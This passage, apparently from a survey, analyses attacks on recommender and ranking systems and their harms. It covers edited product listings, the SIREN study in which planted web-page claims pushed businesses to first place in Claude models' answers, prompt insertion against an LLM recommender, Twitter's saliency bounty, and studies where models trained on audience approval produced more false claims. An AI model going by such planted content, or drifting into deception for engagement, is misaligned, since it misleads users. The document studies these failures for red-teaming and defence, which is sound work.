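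On MicroLens, a collection of short videos, C3H took nine target videos from nobody's top 20 to 27.3% of users' top 20. This figure overstates the method's effect, because the researchers chose items that the recommender did not already place prominently, so their exposure could only rise. Fifteen other attacks, some of which added fake user activity instead of editing the listing, reached between 15% and 20%. C3H with a randomly chosen key phrase reached 17.3%. The theory of compression therefore accounts for about 10 percentage points at most, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism. On 14 beauty products, exposure rose to only 2.9% or 6.2%, depending on whether the recommender's prompt contained examples. The edited listings also worked on a second model, Qwen2-VL, where C3H did better than the other attacks in four of six comparisons.

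Feedback makes an attacker stronger. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) attacked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as they answered questions such as which five restaurants in a city are best. The researchers saved the web pages each model found. A second language model edited one page to raise the rank of a chosen business, the target model answered again from the same pages, and a third model reported where the business now ranked. The attacker had up to 20 attempts with each of 23 techniques and was allowed to make false claims.

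The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials with edited pages and in none of 160 answers based on the unedited pages. The 50% success rate includes 32 trials of techniques picked because they had already done well on other questions. In the other 92 trials, which covered the full set of techniques, the rate was 43% (40 of 92). In fresh sessions, the successful pages put the business first again 93.6% of the time with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet. Claims written like ordinary web content worked far better than instructions addressed to the model. The 124 trials came from only eight combinations of question and model, with success rates from 26% to 100%. Caville and colleagues supplied the pages directly, so they did not test whether a live search would return an edited page.

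In *CheatAgent*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked the user's side of the input instead of the item. A language model inserts up to three words into the recommender's prompt, or up to three items into the user's history, beside the parts that most affect the prediction. It has access to the recommender's output probabilities and makes about 490 queries per attack. In tests on P5, a recommender built on a language model, the film a MovieLens user actually chose next appeared among the first five suggestions 21.2% of the time before the attack and 6.1% after it. Inserting random items at random positions in the history lowered the rate only to 20.5%. The attack makes the suggestions worse without promoting any particular item. Ning and colleagues concede that an outsider may be unable to edit the prompt, and propose the method for companies testing their own systems.

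| Study | Data and target | What the attacker sees | Main result | Defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Amazon clothing, VBPR | Full ranking | In the chosen user's top 20: almost never → 53% | None |
| Oh and colleagues | Amazon books, HybridMF | Full model, or replies to fake users | Average rank: 542.5 → 366.0, or 385.0 | None added, but one target had adversarial training |
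| Nazary and colleagues | MovieLens, OpenAI-based system | No feedback | Average rank: 7.00 → 4.67 at best with this user profile | None |
| Guan and colleagues | MicroLens, VIP5 | No feedback | In top 20: 0% → 27.3% of users | Three content filters |
| Caville and colleagues | Saved web pages, two Claude models | Ranked answers | First place in 62 of 124 trials | None |
| Ning and colleagues | MovieLens, P5 | Output probabilities | Correct film in first five: 21.2% → 6.1% | None |

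### Why some recommenders resisted

ATR had much less effect on a recommender called AMR, whose developers used adversarial training. In its general form, this method adds to each item's features f the small change δ that does most damage to the model's predictions, and trains the model to do well anyway:

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of L(θ, f + δ), with the size of δ at most ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for its prediction error, and ε for the largest change allowed. Training the model this way should make its scores change less when someone alters the features slightly.

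On AMR, ATR improved the target books' average rank only from 549.0 to 497.1, and their share of all top-20 places stayed at about 9%. On HybridMF, that share rose from 10.9% to 55.9%. Oh and colleagues suggest that adversarial training explains the difference, but the two recommenders differ in other ways too. A proper test would compare AMR with a copy trained without the perturbations, and would need to include large rewrites, which may shift the features by more than ε. Oh and colleagues also propose training on ATR's own rewrites as a defence but did not try it.

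A recommender called FDSA also resisted, with the average rank improving only from 550.4 to 514.7. Its score depends mostly on each item's identity and the record of who chose it, and editing a description changes neither. The drawback is that text is most useful for new items that have no record. A recommender that relies little on content can also still be vulnerable. Photographs improved the accuracy of VBPR by only 2% in electronics, compared with 23% in clothing, yet with full access Cohen and colleagues still got the product into the top 20 in 60% of electronics cases.

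Three filters that look for unusual content had almost no effect on C3H. Guan and colleagues set them to reject 5–10% of unaltered items, and none changed the targets' exposure by as much as half a percentage point. Cropped photographs and reordered titles are normal on a shopping site, so the filters had nothing unusual to detect.

Systems that rewrite their own inputs can remove some attacks by accident. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, studied a recommender in which a language-model agent with its own memory represents each user and each film. After every interaction, the model rewrites the memories as a summary. The rewriting erased attacks that altered individual words, but not those that planted an idea. Agents built on newer models were harder to attack.

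Hu and colleagues also tested a defence that identifies suspicious agents and cuts them off. In the standard setup, it reduced the share of user agents with planted content in memory from 32.2% to 5.9%, but the share of item agents fell only from 62.5% to 47.4%. They measured what the agents remembered, not how the films ranked, so the effect on recommendations is unknown.

Sonnet sometimes recognised instructions hidden in a page and warned the user about them. It was less reliable with plain factual claims, which were also more effective as attacks. Caville and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a ranking claim that no independent page supports, but they have not tested this.

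### From a higher rank to a harmed user

These researchers chose their target items without regard to harm. Cohen and colleagues and Oh and colleagues picked products at random, and Guan and colleagues picked items that had little exposure. They all raised R while keeping the item close to its original form, without considering H. An edit that raises the rank of a random shirt would presumably also work on a phone charger, whether the charger is safe or faulty.

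The damage depends on what the attacker is selling, and promoting a harmless product can produce the same gain in R as promoting a dangerous one. Suppose a shop has a million users and an altered photograph puts a product in the top 20 for 1.6% of them, or 16,000 people. If the product is an ordinary shirt, those people miss a shirt they might have liked slightly better, and a rival loses some sales. If it is a charger that overheats and 2% of them buy it, the edit has led 320 people to buy a dangerous product.

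Even the 16,000 is uncertain on a live service. VBPR, HybridMF and VIP5 were not trained further once the attacks on them began, and no real shoppers saw the results. If people ignore a product whose picture changed only in ways they cannot see, a recommender that keeps learning may soon lower the product's score. A product with a boastful description might keep its rank longer, because the description could attract real clicks.

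The edits themselves can harm people by misinforming them. One rewrite in the ATR experiments presented a book's author as its main character and so described a different story. C3H adds no words, but it marks words with negative sentiment for deletion, which may include much of a safety warning. In one SIREN trial, the attacker invented a top ranking and a review count for a wildlife tour operator. When the operator ranked second, Sonnet's answer attributed these claims to the business, but when the operator ranked first, the answer presented them as fact. That answer would have misled anyone who relied on it, even if the tour was as good as its rivals.

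CheatAgent is less likely to cause injury. Its irrelevant film suggestions waste a viewer's time, and Ning and colleagues did not check whether any of the films were unsuitable.

A red team could use these methods to test for harm by choosing different items. It would pair each product that human raters judge dangerous with a safe product of the same kind, allow the same amount of editing for both, and compare how far the two groups rise and how many of each get past the shop's safety checks. An entry in Twitter's public contest made a similar comparison when it generated faces to raise a saliency score and looked at which features raised it. If dangerous products rose further than safe ones, that would be evidence that the score itself favours harmful products. If both rose equally, users' safety would depend on whether the shop removed dangerous products before ranking them.

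## Twitter's public contest and the release of ranking code

In the summer of 2021, Twitter invited outsiders to look for harm, which the laboratory studies had not done. It released a model that scores the parts of a picture and paid prizes for evidence that the scores hurt people.

The model chose which part of a photograph appeared in a preview rather than which posts reached a feed, so it was not a recommender. It estimated how likely a person was to look at each part of a picture, called saliency, and a cropping program kept the area around the highest-scoring point. Twitter had trained it on recordings of people's eye movements, so saliency, like predicted engagement, was a proxy based on past behaviour. The contest is still the clearest public case of searching over content using a platform's own learned score. Entrants could compute the score of any picture, and they had to argue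 separately for the harm.

The cropper was already notorious because a user had shown in September 2020 that it kept cutting Barack Obama out of a picture he shared with a white politician. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* recounts that the company's own tests then confirmed unequal treatment, and that the company began showing ordinary photographs uncropped in May 2021. Entrants were therefore testing a model that Twitter was already retiring.

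### Rules and rubric

According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), the contest ran from July 30 to August 6 and was open to anyone with an account at HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for security flaws. Kayser-Bril reports in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that more than 30 individuals and teams entered. They competed for $7,000 in prizes.

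*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how entries were scored. Each entrant submitted code that reproduced the harm and a written case for its importance. The rubric gave more points for unintentional harms, which arise with natural pictures, than for intentional ones, which require a doctored picture. In both groups, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than damage to someone's reputation, mental state or finances. Four judges then raised the score for severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence, among other things. They counted likelihood only for unintentional harms and ease of attack only for intentional ones.

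This rubric is a harm measure in the sense of H because it is a written policy that human judges apply without reference to the saliency score. Its weights still influence which harms people look for. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that rewarding people for finding harms to large numbers discourages them from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. It also asked for clearer definitions and criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores, which would have shown how the judges applied the rubric.

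Instructions can also affect how many failures a red team finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five language models. Instructions that named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined harm led to fewer.

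The finding about detail is firmer because the researchers varied detail deliberately, whereas the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The study does not cover recommenders or human testers, so it does not show that clearer definitions would have led Twitter to miss any discoveries.

### A search over generated faces

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the first prize of $3,500. He started with StyleGAN2, a program that generates realistic photographs of people who do not exist. He ran its faces through Twitter's model and noted the highest saliency score in each picture. Then he made small changes to each face, keeping those that raised the score and leaving the rest of the person's appearance much the same. He compared the high-scoring faces with the originals to see what had changed.

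If S(x) is the highest saliency in picture x, and x₀ is the original face, the search was roughly to

find the x that maximises S(x), with x close to x₀

Unlike the search in the first section, this one has no harm constraint. Kulynych made whatever changes raised the score, then examined those changes for harm. This method suits a tester who does not know in advance what raises a score.

The score rose as skin became lighter or warmer and smoother, and often as faces became younger, slimmer and more stereotypically feminine. ZDNet's *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* reports that the search changed the skin in this way in 37% of cases, made features more feminine in 25%, and made faces younger in 18% and slimmer in another 18%. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* adds that the coder decided what counted as feminine.

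Neither account gives the number of faces. The sample could be as small as 16, since 6, 4 and 3 faces out of 16 give 37%, 25% and 18% when rounded down, but it could also be much larger. With 16 faces, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would run from about 15% to 65%. It would also help to know how many faces became darker or older as their scores rose, because 37% means more if the opposite change was rare.

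Kulynych acknowledged that a week left little time for rigour and that his result could be a false positive. He considered this acceptable because a bounty can draw attention to a possible harm years before anyone has proved it.

In a later test, *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) ran 22,500 pairwise contests between photographs of 739 real people through Twitter's cropper and ranked the faces with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Light-red skin ranked highest and dark-yellow skin lowest, which supports the part of Kulynych's result that found both lightness and warmth raise the score.

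### The other prize-winning entries

The company HALT AI took second place by showing that the cropper rarely picked people with white hair in group photographs. It also examined pictures that included people with disabilities. The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that the cropper sometimes cut out wheelchair users. Roya Pakzad came third with evidence that the model scored English text above Arabic in memes. Vincenzo di Cicco won the innovation prize by showing that emoji with lighter skin scored higher.

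The prize for the most generalisable entry went to a method of avoiding the crop by adding a plain border to a picture. Anyone can use it to protect a photograph from a bad crop or to control what the preview shows. Like the laboratory attacks, it shows that people can control the system's output, but not that doing so causes harm.

### Three companies' croppers

In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane measured how often croppers from Twitter, Google and Apple kept one person's face and removed another's, which saliency scores for single faces do not show. They placed two faces from a research collection at opposite ends of a tall, narrow picture and recorded which face remained after cropping. They made 500 pictures for each pairing of race and gender. The table shows the four pairings of a Black person with a white person.

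| Pair | Twitter: Black / white face kept | Google: Black / white face kept | Apple: Black / white face kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, white man | 206 / 294 | 265 / 128 | 363 / 137 |
| Black man, white woman | 52 / 448 | 299 / 99 | 389 / 111 |
| Black woman, white man | 256 / 244 | 196 / 193 | 385 / 115 |
| Black woman, white woman | 91 / 409 | 209 / 180 | 396 / 104 |

In the remaining Google pictures, the crop fell on the blank space between the faces. Twitter's cropper kept the Black face in 30% of these 2,000 pictures and Apple's in 77%. Prabhu and colleagues warn that such figures are not fixed properties of the models, because changing the lighting, background or proportions of the picture could radically alter the results. A company could therefore choose a setup that made its cropper look fair.

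They also ran 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events through the three croppers. Twitter users had complained of previews that showed women's bodies without their faces, and some suspected that the eye-tracking data came from men who stared. Twitter's cropper produced such previews for 138 of the photographs, or 41%. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across seven albums. Google's cropper cut into the face in three photographs, and Apple's did so in none.

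The saliency maps suggested a different cause from the one users suspected. In the bad crops that Prabhu and colleagues illustrate, the highest-scoring point was on a logo behind the woman or on something she wore. The preview showed her body because it was at the same height as that point. A tester who saw only the crops could easily have misidentified the cause.

Twitter concluded from the contest that the biases seemed to lie in the saliency model itself, and that the model had often learned them from its public eye-tracking data. It warned that other companies might have used the same data. The data is a plausible source of the biases, but the contest did not test this. Apple also trained its model on where people looked, yet when Prabhu and colleagues applied Twitter's cropping rule to Apple's scores, the crop usually favored the Black face. Training on eye-tracking data therefore does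 not always produce a preference for white faces. Retraining Twitter's model on different recordings and repeating the search would test the explanation directly.

### Harm that a company does not count as a bug

After winning, Kulynych questioned how much bounties could achieve. He told The Next Web that algorithmic harm often results from design, not from mistakes. A system that spreads clickbait to maximise engagement may have no "bug" that its owner wants to fix. He told ZDNet that searching a system for bias presupposes that it should exist, and that companies could use bounties to legitimise harmful products.

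Twitter could partly answer this by pointing to its record. It had asked for "harms", a wider category than bias, and it was abandoning automatic cropping because it had decided that people should crop their own pictures. But it gave up little by abandoning the cropper, which Kayser-Bril called relatively unimportant. He said that opening the feed algorithm would be "something else entirely". He also noted that people harmed by biased algorithms are not paying customers, so companies have less reason to pay for these findings than for reports of security flaws, which earn over $10,000 on average.

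Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the contest, gave a different argument for bounties in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. She said that companies tend to hear only the loudest complaints, while groups without contacts at a platform go unheard. A bounty can help those groups be heard, but it gives a company no reason to act on a complaint about something it intended.

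Kulynych's objection is stronger for feeds. If a red team reported that the insulting clip ranks first because people reply to it, the platform could answer that the formula is meant to reward replies.

### What the published feed code let outsiders test

Twitter released code for its feed on March 31, 2023, and an outsider soon reported a weakness in it. GCVE's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in a public register of software weaknesses, describes how a group of accounts could lower a target's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it together. According to the entry, people had already done this in March and April 2023. Twitter replied that the effect of such signals on ranking was "a conscious design decision", according to dbugs' *Redknightlois*.

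A penalty for blocks and reports protects users from posts they would hate, but it also gives organised groups a way to silence people. Twitter could not remove that risk without weakening the protection, though it could try to detect coordinated blocking and reporting. The entry does not estimate how much exposure the targeted users lost.

The 2023 release came with a companion document that listed ranking weights. Bekavac and Mayer cite an early analysis of it, in which one reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the post's author engaged with the reply. Under X's August 2026 weights, a reply counts as much as 10 likes, the same ratio as in the invented example of the two clips. If a reply counted as much as 27 likes in that example, the insulting clip's score would rise from 1.14 to 2.16 and the helpful clip's from 0.80 to 0.97.

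Outsiders could do this arithmetic themselves but could not get real predictions, because Twitter withheld the trained model and its data. Later releases left out different material.

| Release | Ranking weights | Trained ranking model | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately | Missing | Rebuild the formula with substitute predictions |
| September 2025 | All set to zero | Missing | Trace which components can affect a post |
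| January 2026 | Withheld | Missing | Study the design and run example code |
| August 2026 | Published | Outsiders can run it, according to X | Score posts for a chosen user history |

Researchers could use the 2025 code to answer some questions about the system's structure. Bekavac and Mayer established that the explicit multipliers for paying subscribers no longer ran, although the ranking model still received each author's subscription status as an input. They also found that Grok labels posts as left, right or neutral when X turns that function on. Nothing in the release uses the label for ranking, but the code can log how many posts of each kind a viewer saw.

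In all, they found 13 points where running code depends on something that X left out. Because of these gaps, outsiders can't determine how much a subscription helps a post or how often Grok mislabels legitimate posts as spam. The release also contains parts of the 2023 system that no longer run, including references to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A tester who didn't check whether this code still runs could report a form of suppression that X had already dropped.

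The missing weights and models also limit what the code can show about real events. Amnesty International (2025) examined the published code a year after the racist riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack in England. It concluded that X's design played a central role in spreading the false stories that fuelled the violence. The code supports the claim that X ranked posts by predicted engagement and so could favour inflammatory ones. Measuring how much the ranking increased the spread of the false stories would require the actual scores or a comparison with a different ranking.

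The January 2026 release initially made this harder. X withheld the weights "for security reasons", and researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said they had neither the trained model nor the data behind it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it did not allow real auditing. xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), the documentation for the ranking component, describes the contents as example code. X had also moved more of the ranking into a large neural network, so reading the code revealed less than it had in 2023.

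With the August 2026 release, an outside team could try Kulynych's method on a feed. It would hold a viewer's history constant, write variants of a post, build on the changes that raised the score, and ask human raters whether the high-scoring versions were more hostile or misleading. The team would first have to check whether rewording affects the score. If a ranker relies mainly on who has engaged with a post, new wording may barely change the score, as happened with FDSA in the laboratory. Kucenko and colleagues found that neither Twitter nor X had held another public bias bounty, so the team would also have to find its own funding and write its own rubric.

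## Language and video models trained to win an audience

Kulynych raised saliency scores by altering individual faces. A language model can instead learn from texts that score well and write similar ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models this way to win votes from simulated audiences, and separately measured how often the resulting texts were false or otherwise harmful. Moloch in the title stands for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.

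The researchers used two openly available models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models wrote posts about news articles, sales pitches for electronics, and campaign statements for American congressional candidates. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

### Training on readers' choices

In the news task, the model receives an article and an instruction to write a post that will get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. It writes two posts, each after some reasoning that the audience doesn't see. Twenty simulated readers then compare the posts without seeing the article. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays all twenty readers, using a short biography for each. One of them is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each reader comments on the posts and picks one to like.

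The researchers keep the post that most readers picked, along with its reasoning, and discard the other. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the winning text more likely. If a is the article, w the winning text, and π(w | a) the probability that the model gives to w after reading a, training minimises

L = −log π(w | a)

averaged over the articles. This method is known as rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou's other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' comments. With t_i as the comment of reader i, it minimises

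L − Σ log π(t_i | a, both posts)

where the sum runs over the twenty readers. A vote rewards a whole post, whereas a comment may reveal which part of it appealed to the reader.

Keeping the better of two posts is best-of-n selection with n = 2, which is very mild selection pressure. Training made only one pass through each model's texts and took one or two hours per run on a single graphics processor.

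To test the effect of training, the trained and untrained models write posts about new articles, and the simulated readers choose between the posts. A win rate of 50% would mean training had made no difference. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then answers a fixed question, which El and Zou call a probe, about each text. For the disinformation probe, it checks whether the text contains any number or quantitative claim that the source doesn't. Training never used the answers, so the harm measure is separate from the reward.

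### Gains and harms from the same run

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. In both cases, the gain and the harms come from different training runs. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback. In the elections task, the gain comes from Llama and both harm figures come from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single training run, which produced a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

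The table pairs each gain with the harms from the same run. Gains are in percentage points above a 50% win rate, and harms are the shares of texts the probe flagged before and after training.

| Task | Model and method | Gain | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
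| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%, populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | Disinformation 5.70% → 6.97%, populism 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%, unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53%, unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% |

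Many of the starting rates are so low that a few texts make a large percentage difference. In the first row, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, or about one more pitch in 1,024. Qwen's disinformation rose much more, from about 17 posts to about 49. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts won more votes.

El and Zou ran each probe three times, which shows how much GPT-4o's answers vary but not how much the posts would vary if the models wrote them again. Their second experiment gives some idea of that, because it repeated the study with simulated readers whose profiles listed only age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The untrained models had learned from neither audience, yet the rate of disinformation in Qwen's posts was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, while Llama's was 7.78% and then 5.86%. Differences of a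 point or two can therefore arise without training. Llama's fall to 5.53% after training may be mostly chance, since this is close to its other starting rate. Qwen's rise is more convincing because text feedback raised its rate to 4.79% with both audiences, well above either starting rate.

With the first audience, the probes flagged more texts after training in 18 of 20 comparisons. With the second, they did so in 13 of 20, and only misrepresentation and populism rose in every comparison. El and Zou conclude that competition "consistently erodes alignment", which is too strong for disinformation and unsafe encouragement. They acknowledge in an appendix that the effect depends on the audience and the kind of harm.

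False numbers can't explain most of Qwen's gain on social media. Even if every reader had chosen every flagged post, those posts would have added only 2.4 points to the win rate, so at least 5 of the 7.5 points came from posts the probe didn't flag. The errors may be a by-product of a style with more specific details, which readers can't check without the article. In an example about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, the untrained model gave no death toll. The version trained with rejection fine-tuning gave the article's figure of at least 78, and the version trained with text feedback gave 80.

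The disinformation probe would miss an invented quotation, and it would flag a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere. The populism probe looks for charged phrases such as "take back", which can stir voters without misleading them. El and Zou count populism as a harm because it oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and deepens divisions, but not everyone would agree. El and Zou checked 100 of the probes' answers by hand and agreed with 88. They agreed least often on unsafe encouragement, with 16 out of 20.

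Real people took part only in a test of sales pitches. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the sales gain carries over to people, but nobody has shown the same for the posts or campaign statements. Participants chose between pitches without buying anything, so they never discovered a false claim. One of the trained model's pitches described a watch case as silicone, although the material wasn't in the product's description. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications, which would weaken the incentive to produce them.

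### Text and video trained on real clicks

Companies already train generators on what real users do. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. Facebook advertisers often try several texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers used these records to train a reward model that predicts which of two texts will get more clicks per view. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise

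r(x, y) − β KL − α length(y)

where x is the advertiser's text, y the rewrite, r the predicted reward and KL the divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β set the strength of the two penalties. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. This is a small case of over-optimisation that the developers noticed and corrected, which is easier with length than with a misleading claim.

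In a ten-week experiment with 34,849 American advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained only to imitate selected ads. The rates were roughly 3.3% and 3.1%, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative increase was about 0.7% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues also counted views, ads and versions of each ad. They describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which they did not count because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. They did not report whether the texts were accurate or customers were satisfied. Advertisers had to select each text before it ran, so they could reject false claims, but they could also profit from them.

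In *Beyond Quality*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write ad headlines for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote. Its reward averaged five scores: predicted clicks, faithfulness to the ad, variety, the number of headlines and correct formatting. The researchers then retrained the model with each score removed in turn. A separate measure of faithfulness fell from 76.7 to 75.1 without the faithfulness score, and to 76.2 without the click score. In this system, rewarding clicks alongside faithfulness therefore did not make the headlines less faithful.

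A headline can be faithful to its ad and still cause harm. Wang and colleagues give an example of an ad for anti-ageing injections whose original headline was aimed at people over 30. For younger users, the model wrote a headline urging them to start early to prevent "Sagging Apple Cheeks". This could pass a faithfulness check because the ad discusses the cheeks, but it promotes a medical procedure to people who may not need it. Wang and colleagues write that advertisers must approve headlines and that the platform runs risk checks before using them, but they don't report how many headlines fail.

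ByteDance added a safeguard for TikTok's video ads because its developers recognised that clickbait could perform well. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on click rates and another on people's judgements of quality. To collect the click data, they made 12 videos for each product, showed them to users at random, and compared the best and worst performers. They required at least 1,000 views per video, but chance can still cause large differences with that many views. If 12 videos each had 1,000 views and the same true click rate of 3%, the most-clicked would get about 39 clicks and the least-clicked about 21. This may partly explain why the click-based reward model identified the better performer in only 61% of pairs.

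The reward model trained on human judgements identified it in just 53% of pairs, so those judgements are poor predictors of what people click. Bu and colleagues then compared three ways of training the generator. The table shows how often each reward model scored the resulting video higher than one the generator made before reward training.

| Reward used in training | Preferred for clicks | Preferred for quality |
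|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| 60% clicks, 40% quality | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Including quality in the reward barely reduced predicted clicks. But the same two models supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the generator may have learned their errors as well as their preferences. The quality standard also rewards grabbing attention and doesn't measure whether an ad harms the viewer.

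Both companies tested their systems on live users. Xiaohongshu's headlines raised click rates by 1.4% and advertiser value by 4.0%. Advertiser value weights conversions, such as purchases, by how much advertisers bid for them. In the TikTok experiment, reward training raised click rates by 2.7%, conversions per click by 2.6% and advertiser value by 9.6%. Conversions are better evidence than clicks that people wanted the product, although someone may also buy a product because they believe a false claim about it. Neither company reported complaints, refunds or a count of misleading ads from the live tests.

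A developer can also penalise clickbait while the model is writing. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, score each possible next word y as

log p(y) + λ₁E(y) − λ₂C(y)

where p(y) is the language model's probability for the word. E measures engaging features such as curiosity or emotion, and C is a classifier's estimate that the headline is becoming clickbait. Raising λ₂ is a soft version of the harm constraint in the red team's search. It makes clickbait less likely without ruling it out.

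The classifier was trained on Reuters headlines and clickbait versions of them written by GPT-4o-mini. It separated new examples almost perfectly, but it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's style rather than clickbait in general. Aperstein and colleagues collected no clicks or human ratings, and their evidence for the rewrites is five examples. One original headline was about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract. Without the penalty, the rewrite was a question about what was behind the investment. With the penalty, it left out the sum and included the question "at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which is arguably closer to clickbait. Collecting human ratings and real clicks could show whether the penalty reduces clickbait and how many clicks it loses.

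### Video ads for predicted interests

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with more than 400 million daily users, has connected a video generator directly to its recommender. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system makes video ads to match viewers' predicted interests. Most recommenders, including Kuaishou's earlier OneRec, can only choose among existing videos.

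Kuaishou's system first converts existing videos into two sets of numerical codes, one for content and one for style. A recommendation model uses a viewer's profile and history to predict the codes of a video that would interest them. An ordinary recommender would look for an existing video with similar codes. Kuaishou's system instead passes the codes and product information to a language model, which writes instructions for each shot. Software agents plan the pictures, sound and effects, call on other models to produce them, and revise the result up to twice.

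Predicting the codes takes about a tenth of a second, but making the video takes about three minutes, which is too long for a viewer to wait. The system therefore stores finished videos by their codes. If none is suitable, it shows the nearest match and queues the missing video to be made for future use. This means a video is matched more to a predicted interest, which many people may share, than to one person.

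The reward for training has user feedback F as its goal and sets minimum levels for two other scores:

R = F − λ_a max(τ_a − A, 0) − λ_q max(τ_q − Q, 0)

F combines clicks, likes, purchases and similar actions with predictions from Kuaishou's ranking models. A measures how well the video matches the predicted interest, and Q measures its visual quality, sound and effects. Their thresholds are τ_a and τ_q. If τ_q is 0.7 and λ_q is 2, a video with a quality of 0.6 loses 0.2 from its reward. A video with a quality of 0.8 has no quality penalty, but gets no bonus for exceeding the threshold. The system adjusts both penalty weights during training according to how far the videos fall below the thresholds.

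Neither the reward nor the evaluation measures harm. Three AI judges rated how well the videos followed their instructions and how well they worked as ads. One criterion penalises content that the instructions didn't ask for, but this wouldn't catch a false claim in the instructions. Another gives points for opening with a viewer's "pain-point" and for an urgent call to action, so an ad that frightened people into buying could score well. Twenty people, including engineers, product managers and advertisers, also compared the videos with those from an older production process. They preferred the new ones 52.9% of the time and the old ones 34.4%.

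In live tests, the full system earned 5.46% more advertising revenue than Kuaishou's older recommender and 1.87% more than a newer one that also predicts codes. The improved codes alone raised revenue by 0.90% when the system still chose from existing videos, so generation and its training added about 1%, although Cheng and colleagues attribute the whole 1.87% to personalised video generation. The paper does not report how long the tests ran or give a margin of error.

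### When the catalogue has no limit

A recommender with a fixed catalogue can show only what somebody has already made. If none of the catalogue's ads for a slimming tea claims that the tea cures diabetes, the recommender can't show that claim, however many clicks it would get. A generative model can produce it, and if the claim gets more clicks than the existing ads, training on clicks will make similar claims more common unless a penalty or filter stops them.

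In the red team's search, x then ranges over everything the generator can make as well as the existing items. Expanding the range can't lower the highest achievable score or the highest score among harmful items. Cheng and colleagues tested four codes each for content and style, with 8,192 possible values for each code. This allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, though most may not correspond to a sensible video. Generation also makes experiments easy, whereas in the creators' game, the effort that tricks require limits how many a creator will use.

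Real clicks can correct Kuaishou's ranking models when the models overrate an unusual new video, but those clicks would reinforce the diabetes claim if viewers believed it.

A platform has more control over a generator than over human creators. It can limit how far the generator diverges from its starting model, as Meta and Kuaishou do, and test it before any user sees its output. A platform could add a harm constraint to Kuaishou's formula as one more term, −λ_h max(H − h, 0), where h is now the highest level of harm that the platform accepts. It would be harder to measure H for videos that nobody has watched, and to keep that measure reliable while the generator learns to score well on it.

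## Recommenders trained against a learned reward

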